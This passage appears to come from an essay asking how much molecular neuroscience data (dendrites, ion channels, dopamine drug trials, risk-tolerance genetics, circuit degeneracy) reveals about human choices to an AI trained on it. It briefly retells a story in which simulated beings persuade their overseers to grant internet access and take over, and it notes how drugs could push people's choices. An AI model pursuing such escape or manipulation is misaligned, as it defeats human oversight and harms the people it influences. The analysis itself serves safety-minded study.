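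A dendrite with this property can in principle compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. A unit that adds its inputs and compares the total with a threshold cannot do this, because if each input alone exceeds a positive threshold, so does their sum. In the human dendrite, one input triggers a large spike, while two together are too strong and trigger only a small one. Gidon and colleagues demonstrated the computation in a simplified model. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the cell body in that model fires if at least one input is present, and some other dendrites respond only when inputs arrive together, so a single cell performs a computation that usually takes a small network.

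Neither result settles how special human neurons are. In *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, Fişek and Häusser (2020) note that human dendrites were less excitable than rodent dendrites in layer 5 but more excitable in layers 2 and 3. They could not say whether the human cells do something new or differ only in degree from those of other mammals. Matthew Larkum, one of the researchers behind the layer 2/3 study, said in a news item from ECN Berlin that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species.

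Patients' tissue also doesn't perfectly represent human tissue in general, because the patients differ in illness, medication and age. *Layer V Neocortical neurons from individuals With drug-resistant epilepsy* raises the possibility that epilepsy itself reduces the activity of HCN channels, one of the channel types in the ten-species comparison.

Monkeys share a trait of cortical neurons that had seemed to be a human speciality. Researchers had found that HCN channels affect neurons in the upper layers of cortex much more in humans than in mice, and make the human cells especially sensitive to slow rhythms. *HCN channels reveal conserved and divergent physiology in supragranular pyramidal neurons* (Radaelli, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the same properties in squirrel monkeys and two species of macaque. In one type of cell, the effect was stronger in macaques than in people. The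 trait is therefore at least 36 million years old, and an AI that learned about it from human tissue would have learned something that people share with other primates.

### Do the differences bear on what people choose?

A dendrite that computes "exclusive or" might help a person reason, but the finding doesn't show what its two inputs represent. They might represent an object's colour and position, or something that nobody has a word for, depending on which cells connect to the dendrite. Similarly, the missing channels in layer 5 could affect the brain's energy budget without making a person prefer the certain 50 dollars to the gamble. These findings pass the specificity test, unless someone finds the same features in another species, but they fail the other two tests.

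*Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues, 2018) provides the closest link between single human cells and behaviour. The team collected tissue, brain scans and IQ scores from 46 surgical patients. In the 25 patients whose cells they could reconstruct (72 neurons in all), the average total dendrite length of a patient's neurons correlated with IQ at r = 0.51. The team also recorded spikes from 129 neurons in 31 patients. During rapid firing, the voltage of a spike rises more slowly. In patients with an IQ above 100, it rose at 84 percent of its initial speed, compared with 74 percent in the others.

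A correlation of 0.51 between dendrite length and IQ is modest for prediction. IQ scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points, and knowing someone's dendrite length would reduce the typical error to about 13. If both quantities are normally distributed, their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²), or about 0.22 bits. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the median number of reconstructed neurons per patient was two. Drift rate in the drift-diffusion model is closely related to general cognitive ability, so dendrite length might weakly predict how many mistakes a person makes when judging pixels, but not whether they like gambling. An IQ test would measure ability better and much more easily, since measuring dendrites requires tissue from brain surgery.

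Most human-specific findings do not distinguish one person from another. *Electrophysiological classification of human layer 2–3 pyramidal neurons reveals subtype-specific synaptic interactions* reports recordings from more than 1,400 neurons and 1,400 connections in human temporal cortex. The cells fell into four electrical types, and the principles of their connectivity held within individual patients. Findings that are true of everyone cannot explain why one person takes a gamble and another does not, but they would help in simulating either person's brain.

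### AI that predicts and designs channels

AlphaFold2 learned from measured protein structures and the amino acid sequences of related proteins. It tends to predict a single shape for a protein, but an ion channel changes shape as it opens and closes. *Harnessing AlphaFold to reveal hERG channel conformational state secrets* describes a way around this for hERG, a potassium channel that drug developers try to avoid blocking because doing so can disturb the heart. The researchers gave AlphaFold2 fragments of structures typical of a particular state, and it built closed and inactivated forms of the whole channel around them. They checked these models against simulations and experimental data.

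Sequences alone can show which parts of a channel matter. If two positions in a protein tend to change together over evolution, they probably depend on each other. In *Identification of novel functional sites in the Cav1.3 calcium channel α1-subunit*, Tang, Hermenean and colleagues (2026) used this principle to predict important positions in a human calcium channel. They then altered previously uncharacterised sites and recorded the currents. Some changes stopped the channel conducting, while others made it more active in complex ways.

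Researchers can also make channels that never existed in nature. In *Bottom-up design of Ca2+ channels from defined selectivity filter geometry* (2025), Liu, Weidle and colleagues began with the filter, the narrow ring of amino acids that determines which ions can pass. They placed four or six negatively charged amino acids around a calcium ion at chosen distances. They then built the rest of the channel around this ring with RFdiffusion, a program that turns random noise into a protein backbone step by step. They used ProteinMPNN, another neural network, to choose amino acids that should fold into that backbone, and AlphaFold2 to check the result.

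The team tested 71 designs in cells. Twenty appeared to let ions through, nine of those formed particles with a visible pore, and the team measured currents in detail for two. Both passed almost five times as much current in a calcium solution as in a sodium solution four times as concentrated. The effect was not large in absolute terms, since roughly half of the calcium current in the test cells came from channels the cells already had. But when the team imaged one design, its structure was nearly identical to the plan.

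RFdiffusion started from RoseTTAFold, a network that had already learned how proteins fold, according to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*. The main gap in the data was in proteins that sit in a membrane. Most known structures are of proteins that dissolve in water, so the team had to adapt its tools, as UW Newsroom's *Proteins critical to cell electrical signaling built anew* explains.

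IBDC's *Cryo-EM structure of a de novo designed transmembrane protein tmZC8-BTB* (2025), an entry in a structure database, describes artificial channels that respond to voltage, let negative ions through and can suppress the firing of neurons. Researchers can design such a channel without knowing what the neurons do, but to change a particular behaviour they would still have to find out which neurons to silence.

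Developers can also give such tasks to general-purpose language models. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) includes a test in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to design a potassium channel from a one-sentence description of its function. The model recalled the short sequence that forms the filter in natural potassium channels and built a protein around it. This task involved no more psychology than RFdiffusion's, but a general-purpose language model retains what it has learned from human writing, whatever the task. Shah's rule is mainly about the task, so a developer also has to consider how much the chosen model has already learned about people.

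### Simulators that learn

The equations of the cell contain many numbers that nobody can measure directly, such as the density of each channel on each branch. AI methods can now estimate them from recordings. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) estimated the rates at which a channel opens, closes and inactivates from currents in HEK293 cells, a laboratory line derived from a human embryonic kidney. Although the cells are human, the data are no more informative about human decisions than data from a squid. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models* trained its networks on curves that describe how far and how fast gates open at each voltage, taken from 2,400 of the catalogued channel models.

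*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tests whether a network can recover ion channel gates from simulated recordings. Researchers trained the network on only time, current, voltage and the type of experiment. They withheld the gates, their number and their equations, but built in some general physical assumptions, such as that hidden quantities relax towards levels that depend on voltage. According to the paper's subtitle, recovering a hidden state does not certify the mechanism, which limits what scientists may conclude from a good fit.

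The most ambitious of these tools is *Jaxley* (Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues, 2025), a simulator built to train detailed neuron models in the same way as artificial neural networks. For each parameter, it calculates how a small change would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters at once. In a network of 2,000 neurons and a million synapses, it did this calculation for 3.2 million parameters in 144 seconds. Doing the same calculation by changing one parameter at a time would have taken more than two years.

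The team fitted single cells to voltage recordings of four neurons from the Allen Cell Types Database. They also fitted a model of a mouse retinal cell and its inputs to 15,000 pairs of checkerboard images and calcium measurements. On images not used for fitting, the model's predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.25 on average and 0.51 at best, so even a single cell in a mouse's eye remains hard to predict. Recordings also leave some parameters undetermined. When the researchers searched for every set of channel densities that matched a simulated recording, the recording tightly constrained the densities in some parts of the cell but only loosely in others. This is an example of degeneracy, in which many different combinations of parts produce the same behaviour.

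Jaxley can also train simulated cells to perform a task, such as making a simple choice. The researchers connected 20 simulated neurons, fed them a noisy signal and trained 109 connection strengths until the network could report whether the signal's average was positive or negative. It was right in 99.9 percent of 1,000 trials. Its mistakes increased as the signal weakened, following much the same S-shaped curve as in people and animals. The network had learned to accumulate evidence, the general procedure that the drift-diffusion model describes. It is not a model of human decisions, because it was trained on artificial noise and correct answers rather than data from human choices. The procedure came from the task, not the cellular equations, and the researchers could have trained the same 20 cells to do something else.

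A larger network learned to recognise handwritten digits with 94.2 percent accuracy. Training changed individual channel densities and synaptic strengths a great deal, but their ranges stayed roughly the same. When the researchers reset some groups of parameters to their starting values, accuracy fell, in some cases to the 10 percent expected from guessing. They concluded that a simulation with realistic overall statistics may still be unable to do anything useful. By the same reasoning, an AI given the typical strength of every kind of synapse in the human cortex would still lack the particular strengths produced by one person's experience.

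## Drugs, genes and donor records that tie molecules to behaviour

Researchers often publish molecular findings together with facts about people, even though the laws of ion channels and synapses contain no information about what a person prefers. Pharmacologists who study a receptor usually want to treat patients, so they describe what a drug does to the receptor alongside what it does to mood, craving or judgement. Geneticists compare variants of receptor genes with answers to questionnaires. Patients who donate brain tissue often take psychological tests before surgery. An AI trained on any of this material learns some psychology along with the molecular biology, and the amount can be estimated.

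### Drugs that change what people choose

Dopamine is a chemical transmitter that acts in the striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in learning from rewards. The brain makes dopamine from L-DOPA, a common medicine for Parkinson's disease. Haloperidol, a medicine for schizophrenia, blocks dopamine receptors. In *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans*, Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues (2006) gave L-DOPA to 13 healthy volunteers and haloperidol to another 13. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had which drug. A separate group of 13 took a placebo.

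Each volunteer lay in a scanner and repeatedly chose between two unfamiliar symbols. In one pair, the better symbol paid £1 on 80 percent of trials and the worse one on 20 percent. A second pair used the same odds for losing £1, and a third involved no money. The volunteers had to learn the odds by trial and error.

The L-DOPA group won £66.70 on average and the haloperidol group £61.00. With 30 gain trials in each of three sessions, guessing would have earned about £45 and always choosing the better symbol about £72. The winnings therefore correspond to choosing the better symbol about 90 percent of the time on L-DOPA and 80 percent on haloperidol. The two groups lost similar amounts (£26.70 and £28.90), so the effect seemed to be limited to gains. Neither drug significantly affected reaction times or the volunteers' ratings of their mood and feelings.

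The researchers explained the difference with a standard learning model. After each trial, the model updates the value Q of the chosen symbol:

Q_new = Q + α(reward − Q)

Here α is a learning rate, and the part in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The probability of choosing symbol A over symbol B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q_A − Q_B)/β))

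where a larger β makes choices more random. The researchers used the same α and β for every group and changed only the effective size of the reward, which they estimated from the scans. If the striatum's response to a £1 win counted as £1 in the placebo group, it came to £1.29 on L-DOPA and £0.71 on haloperidol. Once someone has learned the odds, the two symbols are worth 0.8 and 0.2 times the effective reward. With an illustrative β of 0.3, the model would then choose the better symbol 81 percent of the time on haloperidol, 88 percent on placebo and 93 percent on L-DOPA.

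Knowing which of the two drugs a volunteer had taken would help little with prediction, providing only about 0.014 bits of information about whether they chose the better symbol on a given trial. But one person can give a drug to another, so knowing its effect shows how to push choices in a particular direction. The finding is therefore more relevant to the influence test than to the prediction test. Pessiglione and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism might help explain why some Parkinson's patients start to gamble compulsively when they take drugs that replace dopamine.

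However, later experiments make the direction less certain. In *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* (2023), 31 men each took L-DOPA, haloperidol and a placebo, with higher drug doses than in 2006. The researchers found little credible evidence that L-DOPA improved learning from gains compared with haloperidol, or that the drugs changed the brain's prediction errors. They suggest that differences in dose or design may partly explain this. Both drugs did lower the decision threshold, the distance *a* to each bound in the drift-diffusion model. If *a* fell from 1 to 0.8 with a drift of 1, the average decision time would drop from 0.76 to 0.53 seconds and accuracy from 88 to 83 percent.

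A drug that supplies dopamine and one that blocks its receptors can have the same effect. One explanation is that neurons use some of these receptors to limit their own dopamine release, so blocking them with a low dose of haloperidol can increase it. An AI given only the fact that haloperidol blocks dopamine receptors could easily predict the wrong direction for the drug's effect.

The effect also depends on the task and the person. In *Evidence for dopaminergic involvement in endogenous modulation of pain relief*, volunteers chose between options with a 75 or 25 percent chance of pain relief, and L-DOPA made them choose the better option less often. *Levodopa does not affect expression of reinforcement learning in older adults* reports no effect on choices people made after learning. According to *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive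 flexibility*, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors and one that activates them both reversed a deficit in learning from positive feedback in people with stimulant use disorder, but neither had this effect in healthy volunteers.

Other transmitters affect choices differently. In *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, the antidepressant citalopram, which acts on serotonin, made people more likely to act rather than hold back, whether they stood to gain or lose. Ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, changes the choices of monkeys. An AI can learn from such results which way a drug shifts choices, but only for the dose, task and group tested. Using that knowledge to influence someone's choices would still require giving them the drug.

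### Genes and the willingness to take risks

A genome-wide association study tests a very large number of common differences in people's DNA, called variants, to see which are associated with a trait. In *Genome-wide association analyses of risk tolerance and risky behaviors*, Karlsson Linnér and colleagues (2019) first analysed data from 939,908 people of European ancestry. They were either participants in UK Biobank, a British health research project, or customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe. The UK Biobank participants answered yes or no to the question "Would you describe yourself as someone who takes risks?"

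The analysis found 124 variants linked to risk tolerance, in 99 regions of the genome. The links were extremely weak, and no variant explained more than 0.02 percent of the variation between people. The team then checked 123 of the variants in ten smaller groups with a combined 35,445 people. If the original links had been chance findings, about 62 of the variants would have had effects in the same direction as before. In fact, 94 did, so most of the links are real.

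Geneticists combine many variants into a polygenic score to improve prediction. The score for risk tolerance combined a million variants, according to UC San Diego's *Large Study Identifies Genetic Variants Linked to Risk Tolerance and Risky Behaviors*. In about 35,000 people whose data the team had not used to build the score, it explained 1.6 percent of the variation in risk tolerance beyond what sex, age and ancestry explained.

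The formula that converted the correlation between dendrite length and IQ to bits, −½ log₂(1 − r²), also works here, with the share of variance that the score explains (R²) in place of r². This works because knowing the score multiplies the trait's standard deviation by √(1 − R²), and the uncertainty of a normal distribution falls by one bit each time its standard deviation halves. For R² = 0.016, the formula gives about 0.012 bits, and the typical prediction error falls by less than 1 percent. A person's sex provides more information. In UK Biobank, 34 percent of men and 19 percent of women described themselves as risk takers, which comes to about 0.021 bits in a group with equal numbers of each. According to UC San Diego, the researchers themselves warn that the score cannot meaningfully predict a particular person's risk tolerance.

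Self-description is an imperfect guide to what people do, but polygenic scores don't seem to predict actual choices any better than they predict self-descriptions. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a player earns money for each pump of a virtual balloon but loses it if the balloon bursts. *Polygenic contributions to performance on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task* reports correlations of 0.13 and 0.09, or about 0.012 and 0.006 bits of information, for scores built from one group of players and tested on another. The score from Karlsson Linnér and colleagues explained 0.6 percent of the variation in how readily people exceed the speed limit, and only about 0.15 percent of the variation in how much they drink.

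The study also tested popular ideas about which chemicals make people take risks. The 132 earlier articles the team found focused mainly on dopamine, serotonin, cortisol, oestrogen and testosterone. Variants in genes related to these five were no more strongly linked to risk tolerance than variants elsewhere. The results pointed instead to glutamate and to GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. *Genome–wide association study for risk taking propensity indicates shared pathways* (Clifton, Perry and colleagues, 2018) had also found a link to GABA, but its 436,236 participants came from UK Biobank, so the two studies drew on many of the same people.

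The genetic result for dopamine is compatible with the drug experiments. A dopamine drug could change someone's choices even if inherited differences in dopamine genes hardly affect who takes risks. Similarly, pressing the brake slows a car, though differences between brakes explain little about why some people drive faster than others. An AI that learned only from the genetics could miss an effective way to influence people, while one that learned only from the drug experiments could be wrong about why people differ.

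### Single genes that failed to predict behaviour

Before genome-wide studies were affordable, researchers usually picked one gene that seemed relevant, such as a gene for a dopamine receptor, and compared its variants in a few hundred people. Many of these studies reported large effects on personality or mental illness. Karlsson Linnér and colleagues checked the 15 dopamine and serotonin genes that earlier research on risk tolerance had tested most often and found no meaningful effect.

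The same thing happened with depression. The most popular candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries serotonin back into cells. In samples of up to 443,264 people, 18 much-studied genes were, as a set, no more closely linked to depression than other genes. *Those Evenings of the Brain* (Deary, Harris and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar series of discoveries and failed replications in intelligence research, with the gene for apolipoprotein E as a glaring exception.

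Sample size explains much of this. A study needs about 39,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a variant that explains 0.02 percent of the variation, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive. With 300 people, the chance of a positive result is about 6 percent, barely more than the 5 percent expected if the variant had no effect, so almost any positive result from a study that small is uninformative.

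Researchers still make such claims. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) reviews reports that particular genes change how exercise affects depression. It describes many of them as biologically plausible, but says a single common variant is unlikely to have a large effect that holds across different groups.

An AI trained on the older papers could learn false things about people, which would make its predictions worse. If it gave a 70 percent probability to something that happens half the time, it would lose about 0.13 bits per prediction compared with a guess of 50 percent, roughly ten times what the polygenic score adds. The number of papers in a dataset that mention both genes and behaviour is therefore a poor measure of how much the dataset reveals.

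### Neurons from donors with known IQ scores

Human brain tissue often comes with a lot of information about the donor. The study by Goriounova and colleagues that linked dendrite length to IQ includes a table of all 46 patients' IQ, age, sex, diagnosis and epilepsy drugs, so anyone who uses the paper to learn about human neurons also gets a short psychological record of each patient. The IQ scores range from 62 to 125 and average about 90.

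Dendrite length provides 0.22 bits about IQ, far more than the 0.012 bits the polygenic score provides about risk tolerance, but the estimate comes from 25 patients rather than about 35,000 people. With so few patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.51 runs from about 0.14 to 0.75, or from 0.015 to 0.60 bits. At the low end, dendrite length would be scarcely more informative than the polygenic score.

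The team checked whether illness could explain the result. The tissue looked healthy, and neither the cell measurements nor IQ correlated with how long patients had been ill or how often they had seizures. These checks help, but with so few patients they could miss a moderate effect.

Heyer, Wilbers and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later studied verbal ability using tissue from 59 patients in *Expansion of cortical layers 2 and 3 in human left temporal cortex* (2021). In the left half of the brain, which handles language in most people, patients with higher verbal IQ scores had thicker upper layers of cortex and larger neurons. The thickness of these layers explained 66 percent of the variation in verbal IQ. There was no significant link on the right, which is consistent with an effect involving language. However, the 66 percent comes from 16 patients, and estimates from small samples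 often shrink in larger ones.

Gargus and Haier (2025), in *Toward a Molecular Biology of Human Intelligence*, are hopeful that biology can explain intelligence, but they describe findings about neurons and dendrites as inconsistent and see no compelling evidence of strong causal links. An AI could reasonably learn from this work that people with larger neurons may score higher on tests.

### Do small effects add up?

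Goriounova and colleagues argue that very small differences between neurons, multiplied by the enormous number of neurons in the cortex, may lead to large differences in ability. Gargus and Haier argue along similar lines, and Deary and colleagues reply that the evidence so far does not support them. The dispute matters less for prediction than it may seem, because an IQ score already reflects the work of the whole brain. Its correlation with dendrite length therefore already includes any effect of small differences accumulating across billions of cells.

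Combining genetic variants improves predictions of risk tolerance. The best single variant explains less than 0.02 percent of the variation, while a score combining a million variants explains 1.6 percent. Larger samples would improve the score, but Karlsson Linnér and colleagues estimate that common variants account for only about 4.5 percent of the variation in their measure, so even a perfect score built from them would provide only 0.033 bits of information. Twin studies put the total genetic contribution at around 30 percent, or 0.26 bits, but nobody knows how to predict most of that from DNA.

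No much larger study seems to have changed these findings. *Genetic Predisposition and Infidelity*, a review from September 2026, still relies on the 2019 analysis for risky behaviour. Deary and colleagues say that DNA scores typically predict 3 to 4 percent of the variation in intelligence, or 0.022 to 0.029 bits. Height is much easier to measure, but geneticists still needed data from 5.4 million people to map the 12,111 common variants they found for it.

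An AI could also combine different kinds of data. Ten uncorrelated measurements that each explained 1.6 percent of the variation in a trait would together explain 16 percent, or provide about 0.13 bits of information about it, but biological measurements overlap in practice. *Genes associated with cognitive ability and HAR show overlapping expression patterns* (2023) reports that genes linked to IQ are especially active in two types of human neuron with long dendrites. A genetic score and a measurement of dendrites might therefore provide some of the same information.

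The AI would also need all ten measurements from the same person. Even if it had memorised every published genetic study, it could not calculate a reviewer's score without that reviewer's DNA. But someone can use a drug on a stranger without their DNA, even if the effect varies from person to person.

A weak genetic score is more useful for selecting people from a large group than for predicting what one person will do. About 27 percent of people in UK Biobank would call themselves risk takers if men and women were equally represented. If the trait underlying their answers is normally distributed and the score explains 1.6 percent of its variance, the share would be about 34 percent among the tenth of people with the highest scores. A company with DNA from millions of customers could profit from that difference, even though most of the people it selected would not call themselves risk takers.

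Some facts about a person reveal more in combination than they do separately. In the experiment on stimulant use disorder, one of the drugs changed how people learned from rewards in one group but not in another, so knowing only that a person had taken it was not enough to predict its effect. Knowing the diagnosis as well would remove much of the uncertainty. Clinical records often contain the drug, the diagnosis and the resulting behaviour together, so a developer who wanted to remove psychological information from molecular data would do better to start with these records than with genetic scores.

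## Whether minds can be worked out from molecules

A developer could delete every clinical record, questionnaire and IQ score from a molecular dataset and still face an objection. A sufficiently capable AI might not need them, because it could work out how people behave from how their nerve cells work. If so, even ion channels would be an unsafe subject for a restricted AI. The argument goes as follows:

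1. The physical state of people's brains and surroundings fixes what they choose.
2. Molecular neuroscience supplies the laws that govern this state.
3. A capable enough reasoner can follow laws to their consequences.
4. Such a reasoner can therefore derive what people choose.

Taken literally, the conclusion doesn't follow. Laws describe how a state changes, so they predict something only when combined with a starting state. Newton's laws alone, for example, aren't enough to calculate where Mars will be tonight. The argument therefore depends on how much of the starting state is given along with the laws, and how much of the rest a clever reasoner could infer.

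### Chance in the brain

The claim that physical states determine choices is disputed mainly by philosophers who think the mind is partly non-physical. Chance is a more practical difficulty, because transmitter release is partly random, and so is the evidence in the drift-diffusion model. In the earlier example with a drift of 1, someone who knew a person's settings exactly would still mispredict 12 percent of their answers.

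This weakens the premise, but what remains is enough for the argument, because a model of a human does not have to be perfect. If the physical state fixes only the probability of each choice, a reasoner who knew the state could still predict most of those answers.

### Molecules that control memory

The philosopher John Bickle has made perhaps the boldest case that molecular mechanisms explain behaviour directly, an approach he called "ruthless reductionism". His case rests on experiments like one from 1992, in which Alcino Silva and colleagues bred mice without the gene for one form of calmodulin kinase II, an enzyme that helps to strengthen synapses. Long-term potentiation was impaired in slices of the mice's hippocampus, and the mice were worse at finding a hidden platform in a pool. Bickle argues that theories about circuits or information processing can help scientists find a molecular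 mechanism, but that once they have found it, the explanation goes directly from the molecules to the behaviour, by way of the nerves that connect the brain to the muscles. Bickle (2021), in *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, counts work on CREB, a protein that regulates genes, among the successes of this kind of research.

Bickle, De Sousa and Silva (2022) give a more recent example in *New research tools suggest a "levels-less" image of the behaving organism*. Mice explored one unfamiliar place and then a second, either 5 hours or 7 days later. Two days after that, they received a mild shock in the second place. Mice with the 7-day gap later froze in fear only where they had been shocked. Mice with the 5-hour gap froze in both places but not in a new one, so they had apparently linked the two memories.

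A receptor called CCR5 ends the period in which this linking can happen. It becomes highly active in memory-storing neurons 6 to 24 hours after learning. An hour before the mice entered the second place, researchers activated CCR5 early by infusing a molecule that binds to it. The mice still learned to fear the second place but no longer linked it to the first.

A molecule therefore controls part of what a mouse remembers, as Bickle's view predicts. But nobody could work out from the biology of CCR5 which place a mouse fears; the researchers knew because they had given the shock. They also knew that mice link memories because they and others had watched mice do it. Bickle's reductionism is a theory of how to explain behaviour that scientists have already measured, whereas the derivation argument needs an AI to predict behaviour it has never seen.

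Bickle has also moderated the view. He and his colleagues acknowledge that manipulating one component at a time can miss other important ones. They now prefer an account without separate levels, in which molecules, cells and circuits interact in a single system. If they are right, an explanation of the mind needs the cells and circuits as well as the molecules.

### The same mind in different materials

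The classic objection to reducing minds to molecules is multiple realizability, the idea that physically different systems can be in the same mental state. Hilary Putnam introduced it into the philosophy of mind in the 1960s. An octopus, for example, can presumably feel pain, although its nervous system is very unlike a human's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument two premises, that some mental states have several physical forms and that a state with several physical forms cannot be identical to any one of them. By this argument, pain is not identical to any particular state of human neurons.

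In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences. Economists have laws about money, but money can be coins, cheques or shells, and no useful physical description covers all of these and nothing else. Fodor concluded that sciences such as economics and psychology do not reduce to physics, even if every payment and every thought is a physical event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more radical possibility, in which one brain produces the same mental state through different physical states at different times.

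William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that philosophers had used a coarser standard to compare minds than to compare brains. Calling human pain and octopus pain the same state ignores many differences between them, and by an equally coarse standard the brains might also count as the same. Neuroscientists who map brains already use such standards when they identify corresponding areas in monkeys and people partly by what those areas do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places Bechtel and Mundale among the critics who doubt that multiple realizability is as common as philosophers assumed. Kenneth Aizawa, in *Neuroscience and multiple realization* (2009), disputes their argument from brain mapping.

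The derivation argument can hold whichever side is right. Multiple realizability means that many physical states can produce the same mental state, which is compatible with each physical state producing only one. A reasoner with a complete description of a brain could therefore still calculate its choice from that description. The argument is in more trouble if brains made of the same kinds of parts, under the same laws, make different choices.

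David Marr's account of vision suggests why they would. Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels of understanding an information-processing system. The computational level is the problem the system solves, such as finding which of two options is worth more. The algorithmic level is the procedure, such as adding up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold. The implementation level is the physical machinery, which in a brain includes ion channels and synapses. Marr thought that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

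The 20 simulated neurons that Deistler and colleagues trained to accumulate evidence illustrate how loosely the levels are connected. An AI that knows only the implementation cannot tell which procedure a particular brain uses.

### Twenty million lobster circuits

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how closely a circuit's parts determine its behaviour. They studied a small group of neurons that drives the movements of a lobster's stomach. Three kinds of neuron fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order, about once every 1.5 seconds, in a pattern called the pyloric rhythm.

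The researchers simplified the circuit to three model neurons, each with eight kinds of membrane conductance, connected by seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens, which is strong enough to override almost everything else the receiving neuron is doing. They used five versions of each of two neurons and six of the third, with different mixtures of ion channels. Simulating every combination meant running 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits.

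In 4,047,375 of the model circuits, or 20 percent, the neurons fired in the right order. The researchers then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total, all 15 features fell within the normal range. These realistic circuits included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum.

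This is degeneracy on a large scale, and it limits how much we can infer about a circuit's parts from its behaviour. Picking out one circuit from 20,250,000 takes about 24.3 bits. Learning that the circuit produces a realistic rhythm provides 5.5 of those bits and leaves 18.8. More detail about the rhythm helps, since only 633 circuits matched one medium-speed rhythm to within 10 percent on every feature, but choosing between them would still take 9.3 bits. Behaviour can also reveal particular settings. The seventh synapse was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 percent of the realistic circuits, and it is weak in real lobsters too.

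The same simulations show why the laws are not enough to derive behaviour from the parts either. All 20 million circuits obey the same equations and come from the same wiring diagram, yet four-fifths of them fail to fire in the right order. Among circuits with identical synapses but different mixtures of channels, one produced a normal rhythm, while others produced irregular bursts or had a neuron that fell silent. Someone who knew the laws and the diagram but guessed the settings at random would have about a one in 45 chance of getting a realistic rhythm.

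Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show how much real circuits vary. But Prinz and colleagues cited measurements in which the density of a channel differed severalfold between animals, even in the same identifiable neuron. Later models also varied widely. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of 15 parameters covered more than 94 percent of their allowed range in circuits with similar timing. Even if real lobsters were almost identical, the laws would still permit the other settings, so an AI that had only the laws could not tell which settings lobsters have.

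An AI that could experiment on the circuit would do better. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, circuits that behave identically can respond differently to a disturbance, such as an injection of current, and the response can reveal the strengths of their connections. But the AI would then be learning from measurements of a particular animal rather than deriving the animal's behaviour from general laws.

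### How much could a clever reasoner fill in?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* defends the idea that a fast thinker could infer a great deal from very little. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars across the galaxy begin to flicker, one per second. After about six weeks they have delivered 4,194,304 bits, which scientists work out form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. When a second picture arrives ten years later, they start on the laws of motion. The senders are slow, dim aliens who run the human world as a simulation. In half a billion years of human time, which is only three days for the aliens, people learn enough about the aliens' psychology to talk them into providing internet access, and then take over.

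Yudkowsky argues that a limit on inference can be far beyond anything people have achieved. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The limits he gives are that one additional bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and that a bit carries no information about anything with which it is completely uncorrelated.

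Both limits matter for neuroscience. By a rough estimate, English prose carries about one bit per letter, so a million-word textbook on ion channels would contain some 5 million bits, close to the length of the aliens' first message. That might be plenty for inferring the laws of physics, which Yudkowsky describes as not very complicated. A particular brain is much more complicated, with on the order of 100 trillion synapses. Recording even one independent bit about each synapse would take 20 million such textbooks.

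To predict the choice between 50 dollars and a coin flip, an AI might need only a single number for the person's attitude to risk, rather than details of every synapse. But the textbook would have to contain something correlated with that number, and the equations for a sodium channel do not contain it. The humans in the story are limited in the same way, and their best evidence about the aliens' psychology comes from behaviour, when the pictures show aliens moving objects around and making signs.

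The human genome is a more serious worry, because it is molecular data and it helps to build the brain. It has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth at most two bits, so it contains at most one bit for every 16,000 synapses, which is too little to list the strength of each synapse separately. But it can encode rules for growing a brain, much as a short computer program can produce a long output. An AI that could simulate human development from the genome and the chemistry of the womb might in principle derive what newborn babies have in common, including hunger and a dislike of pain. Nobody knows how to do this, and it would not reveal what a person had learned since birth, such as what a dollar is, which someone must know to prefer 50 dollars to a gamble.

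### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

Suppose an AI does receive the wiring and the settings. Scientists already have both for the MOS 6502, the processor in early computers such as the Apple I and, in a virtually identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts photographed the chip, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation accurate enough to play the original games. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours and studied the chip with the methods neuroscientists use on brains.

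One method was to disable one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study damage to a brain area. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. A careless researcher could conclude that the chip has transistors for *Donkey Kong*, although these transistors perform simple operations such as addition. An analysis of the wiring was also misleading, because it sorted the transistors into several types when physically there is only one.

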